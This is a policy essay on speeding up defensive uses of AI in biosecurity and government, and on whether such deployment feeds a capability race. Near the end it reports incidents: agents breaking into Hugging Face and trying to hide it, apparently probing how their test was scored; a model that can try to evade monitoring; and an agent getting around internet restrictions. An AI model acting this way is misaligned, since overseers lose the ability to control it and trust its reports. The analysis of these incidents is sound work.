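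| Early detection | Pay for more sites and more sequencing | Require prompt sharing of results | Need fewer fragments and raise fewer false alarms | The virus must reach the sample |
| Vaccines and treatments | Keep trial sites and factories ready | Agree in advance on evidence | Improve prototypes and find old drugs to test | Immune responses, side effects and production |
| Masks and clean air | Buy stockpiles and equip buildings | Change building codes | Very little | Manufacture and installation |

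Screening has the fewest physical limits, so it should be the easiest of these defences to speed up. The main obstacle is that nobody has made it compulsory for everyone. Funding is a smaller obstacle, but it could still matter because NIST's new duties depend on whether money is available. 王 reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University says NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. A delay at NIST would hold up the whole system, since suppliers can't use verified software until NIST verifies it.

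Better models would help most with detecting biological threats and designing prototype vaccines. They would do much less to shorten a vaccine trial, and almost nothing to put air filters in schools. A biosecurity funder who spent only on AI would therefore miss some of the cheapest ways to get protection sooner.

### How much AI helps a novice in the laboratory

Attackers also have to work with cells and equipment, which gives defenders some time. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of how much language models help people with little laboratory experience, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence,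 using a harmless stand-in.

Half of the participants could use the internet but no language models. The others could also use the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. They received no instructions for the experiments and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

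Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped.

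In one trial, models that did well on written biology tests did not make novices much better at finishing difficult laboratory work. This is good evidence of a diffusion lag on the attacker's side, but so few people finished that the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. The results are consistent with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely.

Partial results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because they chose the analysis after the trial and the range of their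 estimate included no effect.

The trial is weak evidence about later models. Some of the failures came from wrong answers about sequences and materials, which a better model could correct. Others came from a lack of practical skill, which may improve more slowly, though a model that could analyse video of a user's work might help with that too. The participants' conditions differed from a real attacker's in ways that could have helped or hindered them. They were given a good laboratory and materials, but had only eight weeks and no colleagues. The trial also did not test whether AI helps trained biologists, who may benefit more because they can already do the manual work.

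That last possibility could favour defenders. A vaccine company has trained staff who can immediately use a good design from a model, while a novice with the same design still has to learn to grow cells. The advantage would shrink if automated laboratories began to do the manual work for anyone who paid. This is one reason Sentinel Bio plans to work on the security of those laboratories and of companies that do research for hire.

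### Restricting biological models

Developers can also try to delay attackers for longer by restricting the models. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* lists several ways to do this: controlling who uses a model, logging what users do, training the model to refuse certain requests, and leaving dangerous material out of its training data.

Logging use and refusing dangerous requests work best when the developer hosts the model. Once people can download it, the main protection is having left dangerous data out of its training. Evo 2 shows that this protection can be weak if others can train the model on the virus data that was left out. Restricting access to the most dangerous data would make such retraining harder, but it wouldn't remove data that is already public, and vaccine researchers need some of the same information.

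Vetting can work for a small amount of sensitive material. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, controls access to the riskier data and code from the *Science* study of screening software. Companies that make screening tools can apply to see them, while the published paper explains the weakness in general terms. Vetting access to every protein-design model would be much more disruptive, because biologists use these models for ordinary work on drugs and enzymes.

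How tightly developers should restrict models depends partly on how well suppliers screen orders. A protein design does no harm until somebody makes the protein, so reliable screening would let developers give more biologists access to their models. As long as some suppliers don't screen orders, developers have a stronger reason to vet users, and a small vaccine laboratory may have to wait for approval before starting work.

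## What surveys, trials and audits show about AI in government

Many AI defences work only if a public agency acts on time. The new American rules on DNA screening, for example, depend on NIST testing the software in time. A government that can use AI well could therefore speed up other defences, which is the main reason to count public-sector capacity as a defensive use.

Officials also have to keep pace with what they oversee. Suppose developers release a new model every three months and a safety regulator takes six months to test one. After two years, the regulator has tested four of the eight models released. If AI tools cut each test to three months, the regulator could keep up. Emergency services have the same problem when an attack moves faster than they can share information, as do legislatures when a product changes before they finish writing a law about it.

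### Too slow and too hasty

Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, argues that the US federal government is falling behind the private sector in adopting AI, and that this could leave it unable to respond to emergencies that AI causes. She expects the gap to grow. If AI improves faster each year, an agency that stays a year behind will fall further behind in ability.

She also worries about who gains power. Companies that use AI well may make huge profits and lobby more effectively, while officials without technical staff depend on those companies for advice. A government that has been slow to adopt AI may then rush to do so after a crisis. Agencies might install powerful systems without proper tests, at a time when the systems are more dangerous than today's and fewer companies sell them.

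But careless adoption has its own dangers. Whoever controls a government's AI systems could influence its decisions or access its data. An agency might automate work that its AI isn't reliable enough to do. Rival countries might also see the automation as a threat and rush to match it.

Vaintrob prefers measures that help with both the speed and safety of government AI adoption, such as hiring technical staff and organising data. She would also concentrate on certain agencies, including NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the bureau that enforces export controls, which makes her proposal a form of selective diffusion. She thinks it is a mistake to ask whether government adoption as a whole should go faster or slower, because nobody can control it as a whole.

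Her evidence for the gap in early 2025 was indirect. For example, private-sector job adverts were four times as likely as public-sector ones to relate to AI, but adverts measure hiring, not use. Trials inside government provide better evidence of what officials gain from the tools.

### Twenty thousand licences

From October to December 2024, 20,000 British civil servants in 12 organisations had licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year, and 82% of survey respondents didn't want to go back to working without it.

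The Government Digital Service's figure of 26 minutes saved per day with Copilot is an average of users' own estimates. Near the end of the trial, users chose a range for their daily time savings, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The service used the middle of each range and counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes. The trial had no comparison group, so the service couldn't check the estimates against the work of people without Copilot.

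The people who replied also probably liked Copilot more than those who didn't reply. Only 7,115 replied, about 36% of licence holders. Only 2% of them said they had never used it, while usage records suggest that about 20% of licence holders hadn't used it in the previous month. The average time saved depends heavily on what is assumed about the people who didn't reply. If none of them saved any time, it would fall from 26 minutes to about nine, though that assumption is surely too pessimistic.

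A ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), called the methodology robust. It was good enough to show that many civil servants liked Copilot and kept using it, but not whether the government got more done, because the Government Digital Service could not find out how people spent the time they saved. Policy staff also reported that Copilot struggled with nuance and conflicting sources, both of which would be common in an emergency.

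### One department checks the guesses

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, ran a more careful evaluation of its own 1,000 licences. It gave about 70% of them to volunteers and the rest to staff chosen at random, then asked everyone to spend a week recording each task they did with Copilot. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), is based on 300 of these diaries, 82% of them from volunteers.

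The department's evaluators counted time as lost if someone threw away Copilot's output or did a task only because they had Copilot. This correction cut the average saving on a data-analysis task from two hours to 0.6, and on a presentation from 0.8 hours to nothing. The saving on drafting a document held up best, at 1.3 hours.

The evaluators also watched six people do short tasks with Copilot and five without it. Another analyst scored the results out of five without knowing who had used Copilot.

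| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With so few people, one skilled or careless participant could change any of these averages. But the slides show the risk of measuring only time, because by that measure they would have counted as a success. Self-reported time savings may also be unreliable, since diary keepers thought Copilot saved them time on data analysis, while the observed users were slower and less accurate with it.

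Usage records raise more doubt about the 26 minutes. Licence holders in the department averaged 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, or slightly more than one a day. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes to match the larger survey's figure. People who answered that survey probably used Copilot more than this, but a typical licence holder is unlikely to have saved so much time.

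The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement. But it collected little data on this, so it could have missed a real gain. Some groups clearly valued the tool, including neurodivergent staff, who were more satisfied with it than others were. Among diary keepers, 22% had seen Copilot present false information as fact and 43% had not, but the evaluators couldn't tell how many of the 43% had failed to notice it.

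Both evaluations tested Copilot as it was in late 2024. The gap between users' beliefs and observers' findings now matters more than the scores, because newer models may do far better at slides and spreadsheets.

### What the American inventory counts

US agencies have to publish lists of how they use AI. The 2025 inventory, released in April 2026, has 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That is 105% more than the 1,757 it gives for 2024. Other accounts put the growth at about 70% because they use a 2024 count of 2,133, the figure in CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026). Generative AI uses grew faster the year before, from 32 to 282 at 11 agencies, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025).

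A longer list doesn't necessarily mean that officials use AI more. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The White House budget office's (OMB's) *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report off-the-shelf AI in consolidated form, so a chatbot that 50,000 people use every day might add less to the count than a few small experiments. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that some agencies listed ordinary statistical software such as Stata, while others left it out.

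The inventory mostly covers civilian government because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to report. Military AI is the largest omission, and Vaintrob estimates that the Pentagon accounts for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts.

Recorded use is concentrated in big agencies. Brookings found that large agencies listed an average of 211 uses each, compared with 48 at midsize agencies and five at small ones. The five longest lists came from the health department, NASA, Veterans Affairs, Energy and Justice. Of these, only Energy is among the agencies that Vaintrob most wants to speed up. The number of uses is a poor measure of importance, since one good system for testing models at NIST could matter more than a hundred that summarise documents. Still, the growth looks more like general adoption than a deliberate effort to prioritise defensive uses.

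### Why agencies wait

Staffing is one obstacle to using AI in government. Brookings examined more than 56,000 federal adverts for technical jobs since 2016 and found that just under 3% mentioned AI skills. Hiring is slow, especially for jobs that need security clearance, and pay is lower than in industry. President Biden's administration tried to solve this with a hiring drive, and AI adverts rose to 318 in 2024. The next administration then cut the workforce. New employees are easier to dismiss, so the cuts may have removed some of the drive's recent hires, though nobody has published how many. From the start of 2025 to Brookings' report in April 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

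The Trump administration has created the U.S. Tech Force, which brings in technologists for two-year terms. Brookings thinks such programs help but can't replace permanent staff, who know how an agency buys things and are still there when a project needs repair after the technologists leave.

Purchasing also takes time. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including 44 contracts and agreements. Officials told GAO that they lacked technical experts to judge sellers' proposals and had trouble understanding what AI would cost, according to ExecutiveGov. None of the agencies systematically recorded what it learned from a purchase, because its policies didn't require it. An agency could therefore sign a contract without a good data-rights term that another agency had already found. All four agreed to change their policies. GAO's sample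 can't show how common these problems are elsewhere, but an audit like this can find causes that an inventory would miss.

Several approval rules suit software that seldom changes. An agency must approve a system's security before using it, and a major update can trigger another review. If the agency wants to survey the public about a new chatbot, approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act can take six to nine months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Budgeting takes even longer, since agencies start planning a year and a half before the financial year begins.

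The US government has tried to shorten these waits. FedRAMP 20x aims to speed up security approval for cloud services, and the General Services Administration negotiates prices once for all agencies and offers them a shared AI platform. Brookings says these efforts have reduced barriers, but doesn't give figures for how much time they save. The Technology Modernization Fund gives agencies money outside the normal budget cycle and has supported $51 million of projects that use AI, including $10 million for the government's AI Safety Institute and $18.2 million for the State Department to use generative AI in diplomacy. These grants are among the clearest examples of a government choosing which uses to bring forward, though Brookings doesn't report what they achieved. The fund also stopped for two months when its legal authority lapsed.

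Old computers and scattered records are harder to fix with a new rule. A model can't search files that exist only on paper. The Government Digital Service warned that Copilot, once connected to an agency's files, can expose documents that a user should never have had permission to open. Installing the tool takes minutes, but an agency may need months to correct permissions before it can safely turn it on.

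Legal accountability gives officials another reason to hesitate to adopt AI. If a database wrongly stops somebody's benefit, an administrator can trace the error. An AI system's reasoning may be impossible to reproduce, but the agency still has to explain the decision to the claimant. Staff who get little reward for improving a service, and plenty of blame if it fails, have good reason to wait.

### When the government makes the mistake

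Caution can also protect the public. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of an automated risk score. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme estimated people's earnings by averaging their annual income, and billed many welfare recipients for money they didn't owe. Brookings notes that both failures caused financial and psychological hardship, and that the Dutch one contributed to the fall of the government. The damage came from applying a bad rule to a huge number of people at once. Neither system used anything like today's language models, but a more capable system could do the same damage just as easily.

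*AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) lists some of the more sensitive entries in the American inventory. The Bureau of Prisons is developing a system to predict which new inmates will misbehave, and Veterans Affairs is developing one to listen to calls to its crisis line and assess the risk of suicide. Sanders and Schneier think an agency could run any of these sensitive uses responsibly, and that some, such as translation when no interpreter is available, are plainly useful. But they object that most entries are about a sentence long, so outsiders can't judge them.

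They also found that the State Department had ended a programme that used AI to forecast mass killings of civilians. A government chooses AI uses according to its own priorities, and it may prefer scanning grant applications for political alignment, another use on the list, to preventing atrocities. Advocates of selective diffusion usually imagine a government that chooses protective uses.

Dependence on a few suppliers is a different risk. Microsoft's Copilot appears in 102 of the inventory's entries, and Brookings found that contractors helped build 72% of the fully deployed systems whose origin agencies disclosed. Anthropic's Claude appears 25 times. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the administration ordered agencies to stop using the company's software. Agencies that had built their work around Claude would have had to replace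 it because of a dispute they weren't part of.

That dispute also shows why some people don't want the state to adopt AI faster. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that checks on the military, intelligence agencies and police are already weak, and that AI could weaken them further. Contracts often forbid AI companies to keep data on how a government uses their models, so the companies can't oversee that use, and legislatures often lack the access and expertise to do so. Carrying out an illegal order now takes many people, some of whom may refuse or delay. If AI systems did their jobs, there might be nobody left to refuse. Forethought thinks this could, in the extreme case, make a coup possible.

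This objection is strongest for surveillance and law enforcement, and much weaker for a regulator that tests models or a health agency that tracks outbreaks. It is a reason to choose agencies carefully, as Vaintrob proposes, and to strengthen courts, auditors and legislatures along with the departments they supervise.

### Safeguards on paper and in use

When American agencies label an AI use "high-impact", they must take extra precautions, such as testing it before deployment and offering a way to appeal. The inventory lists 445 of these uses. Brookings found that for more than 85% of those already in operation, agencies hadn't reported some of the required information about how they were managing the risks. Some agencies may have taken the precautions without reporting them, but outsiders had no way to tell.

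Agencies also have some freedom to avoid the high-impact label, because it applies only if the AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across two years of inventories and found 32 that had lost their high-risk status, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. One helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. An agent makes the final decision, but may never see a threat that the software puts at the bottom of the list.

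High-impact uses of AI had to meet the government's minimum requirements by April 2026. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reported that several parts of the Justice Department hadn't finished their assessments, which they said were in progress.

Sanders and Schneier prefer a 2016 French law that requires the government to tell people when an algorithm has helped decide their case, to release the algorithm on request and to let them appeal to a human. Canada makes agencies assess the risks of an automated decision system and consult some of the people affected from the start. Sanders and Schneier would add a public comment period and require agencies to respond to the comments. These rules would have helped the families in the Dutch and Australian cases, who needed to know that a machine had flagged them and to reach someone who could correct it.

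Every safeguard takes staff time, and Vaintrob warns that agencies will drop burdensome ones in a crisis, when they matter most. She wants a few strong safeguards that agencies can automate or easily follow under pressure. These include tests before high-stakes use, clear limits on what an agency may automate, and trained staff who can take over if a system fails. The French right of appeal could help with staffing, since an agency that keeps enough people to hear appeals also has staff who still know how to do the work by hand.

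### Readiness for an emergency

Neither British evaluation measured the quality of civil servants' decisions, which saving 26 minutes on emails doesn't necessarily improve. The American inventory counts projects, and GAO's audit covered purchases. A government could do well on all of these measures and still not know whom to contact if AI agents attacked hospitals.

A drill would be a more direct test. Two teams of officials could respond to the same simulated crisis, one with AI tools and one without, and outside experts could judge their decisions without knowing which team had used AI. Organisers could also plant false information in the AI system's answers to see whether officials noticed it. Repeating the drill with enough teams would be expensive, but far cheaper than 20,000 licences, and it would measure how well officials handle a crisis, which is the ability that makes government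 capacity a defence.

Vaintrob wants people to prepare for governments that fail this kind of test. If agencies stay slow, independent auditors and institutions in other countries could do some of their work. If agencies adopt AI in a rush, standby teams of experts could join them with tools and training prepared in advance. A reader of *The AI Adoption Gap* pointed out that agencies would still have to approve the teams' tools, buy them and train staff to use them during the crisis, which might take as long as building their own.

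The objection is serious, but agencies could do much of that work early. They could sign contracts that take effect only in an emergency, approve the security of the tools every year, and give the standby experts clearance and accounts. An agency could test the arrangements by calling the team in without warning and timing how long they take to log in.

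## Whether beneficial deployment feeds the capability race

A hospital that buys AI to protect its network also becomes a paying customer and a good advertisement for the company that built it. If this helps the company develop more powerful models sooner, the purchase could bring forward some of the dangers it protects against. There are at least five ways this could happen:

- Defensive products earn money and attract investors, so developers can afford larger training runs.
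- Techniques and data from defensive work make models better at other things.
- Protective uses make a developer look responsible, so the public and regulators tolerate faster development.
- Rivals see a company or country pulling ahead and hurry to catch up.
- People who feel protected take risks they would otherwise avoid.

Forethought suggests weighing the benefit of having an application sooner against the value of the delay to later AI models that is lost by pursuing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool for installing patches arrives six months early and prevents 1,000 break-ins a month. If its sales also bring every later AI model forward by three days, rejecting the tool makes sense only if three more days of preparation are worth more than preventing 6,000 break-ins. The comparison is much harder for a research agent that brings safety work forward by six months and every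 later model forward by four months.

Forethought notes that even peripheral applications, such as negotiation tools, could slightly speed up or slow AI development. Excitement about them may attract investment, but building them takes talented people away from other AI work. Forethought adds that the balance may change, because the benefits lost by forgoing good applications will grow as AI does more of the world's important work.

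### Whether defenders spend enough to matter

Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, including $1 billion from defensive products that nobody would have bought without a selective programme. Even if AI progress rose in proportion to revenue, the programme would speed it up by only about 2%, or roughly an extra week of progress each year. The real effect would probably be smaller, since extra spending tends to bring diminishing returns.

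Free credits earn nothing at first, and the developer has to pay for the computing, but they could still attract investors. CNA reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for very large stock-market listings when OpenAI announced $1 billion in subsidised help for defenders. Investors might pay more for a company that they expect to sell security services to every bank and water utility, even while those customers still pay little.

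Usage data don't show how large the defensive business is. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, about 44% of the traffic through Anthropic's API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software, involved coding. Anthropic later found that ten tasks made up 32% of its business customers' API traffic in November 2025. Defensive work could be a small part of this traffic, but some of it may be counted as coding, such as when a bank asks Claude to repair a security flaw. Both figures predate Glasswing and measure traffic, not revenue.

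### When one technology brings another

Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling" for the way trying to develop one technology can produce another. His example is brain emulation, scanning a human brain in thin slices and running a copy of it on a computer. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he predicted that work on emulation would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude copy of a person. Neuromorphic AI borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a whole brain, and he considered it less desirable because people could build it without fully understanding it. Funding emulation because it seems safer might therefore produce the more dangerous technology first.

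A technology may still be worth developing even if it helps bring about AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his view that brain emulation would probably make the first transition to machine intelligence safer, but that a second transition to AI might follow, so the overall effect is unclear. Bostrom also favoured enhancing human intelligence, even though smarter people would build AI sooner, because he thought it would be better for more competent people to oversee the change. Forethought makes much the same comparison.

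Of the uses that selective diffusion would speed up, automated alignment research is probably the most closely tied to AI progress. An agent that can plan a safety experiment, write the code and interpret the results can do the same for an experiment on making models more powerful. A developer could switch it between the two in an afternoon.

AI developers already use AI agents heavily in their own research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. The estimate is not independent, because Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings.

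AI has sped up Anthropic's research less than the company's coding figures might suggest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August risk report said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The work that people still do limits the gain. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, the project would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

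Anthropic had commercial reasons to automate its research anyway, so a charity that pays for alignment agents is most likely to speed up the capability race if its work removes a bottleneck that also slows capability research. For example, a reliable automatic reviewer of AI-written experiments would help both alignment and capability research.

The table gives rough judgements about spillover from five uses, based on the skills each one needs.

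| Use | What the work needs | Likely help to general AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Automated alignment research | Planning and running AI experiments | High |
| Finding flaws and writing patches | Strong general coding | Moderate |
| Outbreak detection | Recognising unusual genetic fragments | Low |
| DNA order screening | Recognising dangerous sequences | Low |
| Installing tested patches | Scheduling, checking and restarting customers' computers | Very low |

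A funder worried about the capability race can choose which part of cyber defence to support. Funding a better tool for finding software flaws may also pay for better coding models, while funding patch installation at small hospitals does almost nothing to advance AI capabilities. Much of the backlog is in installation, so funding it protects people with less risk of speeding up the race.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

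Funders who pay for safety may unknowingly be paying for general capability too. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

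| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
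| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

The ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so by that standard the first four safety benchmarks were barely distinguishable from them. A developer could raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

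How strongly a property correlates with accuracy can depend on how researchers measure it. Ren and colleagues looked at calibration, meaning whether a model is right about 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also rewards getting more answers right. A measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

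These correlations show that more capable models usually score higher on some safety benchmarks, but not that work on those benchmarks makes models more capable. A low correlation also doesn't make a benchmark good. The models are now old, but later experiments fit the same pattern. In the tests of AI-written patches by Le and colleagues, for instance, the newer Claude model beat the older one on both measures, so a prize for better patches might largely reward general progress in coding.

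Sycophancy is a more hopeful case. It got worse as the models in the 2024 study became more capable, but the agents in Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiment reduced it with specific training. That experiment excluded methods that harmed general ability, but not ones that improved it. A funder who wanted to avoid speeding up the capability race could exclude both, and pay only for improvements much larger than a more capable model would have brought anyway.

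### Good publicity and bad publicity

If public opposition can make a technology less profitable, as Nielsen argues, public approval should make it more profitable. A company known for protecting hospitals may find it easier to hire researchers, get permission for a data centre or persuade legislators that it needs no new rules.

Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in June. He complained that many news outlets had repeated Anthropic's claims so uncritically that people now assumed Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He said this was untrue. One reader of his blog replied that Schneier couldn't know this without the data he had criticised Anthropic for withholding. AISI's tests also support part of Anthropic's claim, since they found a large jump in hacking ability with both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April.

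Glasswing can be both good publicity and useful protection. It is harder to tell whether the publicity gave Anthropic any more freedom to move faster. On the day Glasswing expanded, President Trump signed an executive order that let developers refuse pre-release government testing, but the timing is not evidence that the programme influenced him.

Work on hacking abilities can also damage a developer's reputation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. CNA reports that the breach included an attempt to hide what had happened, and that OpenAI has faced more scrutiny since. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Developers need tests like this to decide who should have access to a model, so gated access gives them another reason to run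 experiments that can go wrong.

### Rivals who are slightly behind

A selective programme is meant to widen a gap by giving defenders a capability before anyone else. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, studies how such gaps affect rivals. In its model, two countries compete to use a powerful technology, and a disaster would hurt both. Each can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more.

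A country usually waits if it is far behind, because taking a risk gives it little chance of winning, or if it wouldn't mind losing much. The dangerous rival is hostile and only slightly behind, because it has a real chance of winning if it cuts corners. The danger falls if such a rival catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner just behind the leaders near the end of a race, who has the strongest reason to cheat.

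Defenders are only four to seven months ahead of open-weight models, a lead small enough to raise the concern that beneficial deployment could feed a capability race between hostile countries. Giving one side's armed forces access could make this worse. The Soviet Union began working on ways to defeat American missile defences long before there was a shield, and a government that reads about NATO's use of OpenAI's models may also assume the worst.

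Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, suggest that countries can sometimes avoid such a race through a bargain in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue the dangerous technology. Because both sides gain from keeping the bargain, it can hold without anyone to enforce it. In AI, a leader might offer DNA-screening software or help with repairing power grids, provided its rival didn't also learn from this how to build better models.

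There is little evidence that a defensive programme has caused any rival to speed up. Chinese companies released strong hacking models in the months after Glasswing began, but they were already competing with American developers and would probably have released them anyway.

### When safety encourages risk

Suppose each new generation of AI models has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and developers plan to release 10 generations over the next decade. The total risk is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. Safety work then halves the risk per generation to 1%, but developers feel safer and release 20 generations instead. The total risk is now 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2%, which cancels almost all of the benefit. With 15 generations the risk would be 14.0%, and with 30 it would be 26.0%, higher than without the safety work.

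Making a technology safer can lead people to take more risks with it, which economists call risk compensation. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the added risk can outweigh the safety gain. In one of their examples, two countries are not very hostile and one is ahead of the other. If the most powerful version of the technology has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a country uses it, both can safely hold back, and they use the weaker version only if the laggard catches up. If the chance is below about 17%, both always use the most powerful version they have.

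Their formulas imply that cutting this chance from 22% to 16% would raise the overall risk of disaster from about 4% to about 17%. Further cuts would then lower the overall risk, because neither country could become any more reckless. If the chance fell to 8%, the overall risk would be about 9%, still more than twice what it was before the safety improvements.

This is most likely when rivals are cautious. Very hostile rivals may use the dangerous version whatever its risk, so making it safer simply reduces the danger. The result also depends on countries knowing the risks and responding to them rationally. An AI company might respond less to risk, because customers and deadlines also affect its release dates.

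OpenAI announced its $1 billion programme on 3 September, the day it unveiled Astra, a model that it said can sometimes try to evade human monitoring. The company might have felt more comfortable releasing Astra because defenders were getting help, but it might equally have started the programme because Astra was coming. OpenAI also restricted what the public could do with the model, which suggests that the programme had not removed its worries.

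Some defences are less likely to encourage this kind of risk-taking. A company deciding when to release a model may feel reassured by a well-known programme for defenders, but it probably won't notice when a small town replaces the controller at its waterworks.

### Whether a faster race is more dangerous

In the example of 20 generations, the safety work looks useless only because we assumed developers would otherwise have stopped at ten. If they would have released the other ten in the following decade anyway, each with a 2% risk, the total risk over both decades would have been 33.2%. Safety work reduces that to 18.2%, even though the risk in the first decade is almost unchanged. So it matters whether a faster race adds dangerous generations or only brings the same ones forward.

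In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster progress often doesn't raise the total risk. They distinguish the danger of living with existing technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from the danger of developing new ones. Faster progress can reduce the first kind by shortening the wait for better protection. It also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more for safety. In one of their simulations, jumping ten years ahead raises humanity's 65% chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

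The danger from advanced AI is mostly of the second kind. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the risk per year is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If nobody changes their safety policies, doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ but halves the number of years people are exposed to it, which multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1). Doubling the speed therefore leaves the total risk unchanged if ζ is 1 and doubles it if ζ is 2.

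Much therefore depends on whether safety work can keep up. If developers release models faster than anyone can test them, doubling the pace of releases could more than double the risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that governments eventually respond sensibly to danger, and a severe and lasting failure to do so could reverse their conclusion. Their argument also concerns speeding up all technology equally, and they accept that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down research in general. In a 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that the safest rate of progress is usually above zero and may be high. This is a reason not to treat every small acceleration of AI as a harm, but it doesn't justify ignoring a large one.

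### Developers that slowed down

Developers also slowed some of their work in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August that OpenAI had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its newest models for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this training on hold until 28 August. CNA reports that the company slowed development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The overhaul presumably took engineers away from building new models.

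Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

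These pauses could easily matter more than the revenue from defensive products. In the invented example, $1 billion in sales added at most a week of progress a year, while a complete two-week pause would delay progress by two weeks. But the real pauses covered only some of the companies' work and didn't last. AISI has since tested a GPT-6.2 Astra.

The pauses show that a developer with a large defensive programme can still slow down when its own systems alarm it. But because they followed accidents, they are not evidence that selling defensive tools makes a company more cautious. Stopping tests of hacking abilities may leave defenders knowing less about what attackers will soon be able to do.

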